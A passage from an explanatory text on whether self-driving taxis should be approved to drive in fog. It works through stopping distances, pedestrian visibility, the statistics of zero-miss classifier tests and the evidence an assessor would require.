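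A lower speed would also help cars caught in unexpected fog. Suppose a car on a wet road starts braking after one second and decelerates at 4 metres per second squared. It needs about 36 metres to stop from 30 mph, but only about 12 from 15 mph. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian keeps almost half of their contrast at 12 metres, compared with about 12% at 36. This makes recognition much easier, but the evidence would still come from 40 encounters rather than 299. Slowing down is therefore better used to reach a safe stopping place than to justify permitting normal service.

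To earn approval for fog, the company needs at least 259 more encounters without a miss, spread over many days and places. If each car drives in fog for 30 hours a year and has one encounter every 40 miles, 12 cars with trained drivers could collect them in a year. The original 40 encounters count towards the total only if the software and camera have not changed and the company commits now to the full 299. If the results have to support separate approval for fog with visibility above and below 100 metres, each range needs its own test. The assessor would also want to see the log of all tests, relabel a sample of clips and agree a retesting rule. Because even a good classifier can fail a test that allows no misses, the company might prefer to plan from the start for 473 encounters with one miss allowed.

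A single miss among the first 40 would not by itself justify refusing the taxis altogether, because a classifier exactly at the 1% limit would miss at least one pedestrian in 40 about a third of the time. The assessor should still find out why the miss happened, because water on the lens that hides a pedestrian in fog may do the same in rain.

Refusal is the right decision if the restriction cannot protect people. This would be the case if the monitor often fails to detect fog, if the cars cannot stop safely once they are in it, or if the company will not let anyone see how it chose the 3,000 clear-weather encounters. Refusal could also be right for the same classifier in a privately owned car. Excluding fog from the ODD only changes who is responsible for a crash if the car responds to fog by handing control to a driver who has stopped watching the road.
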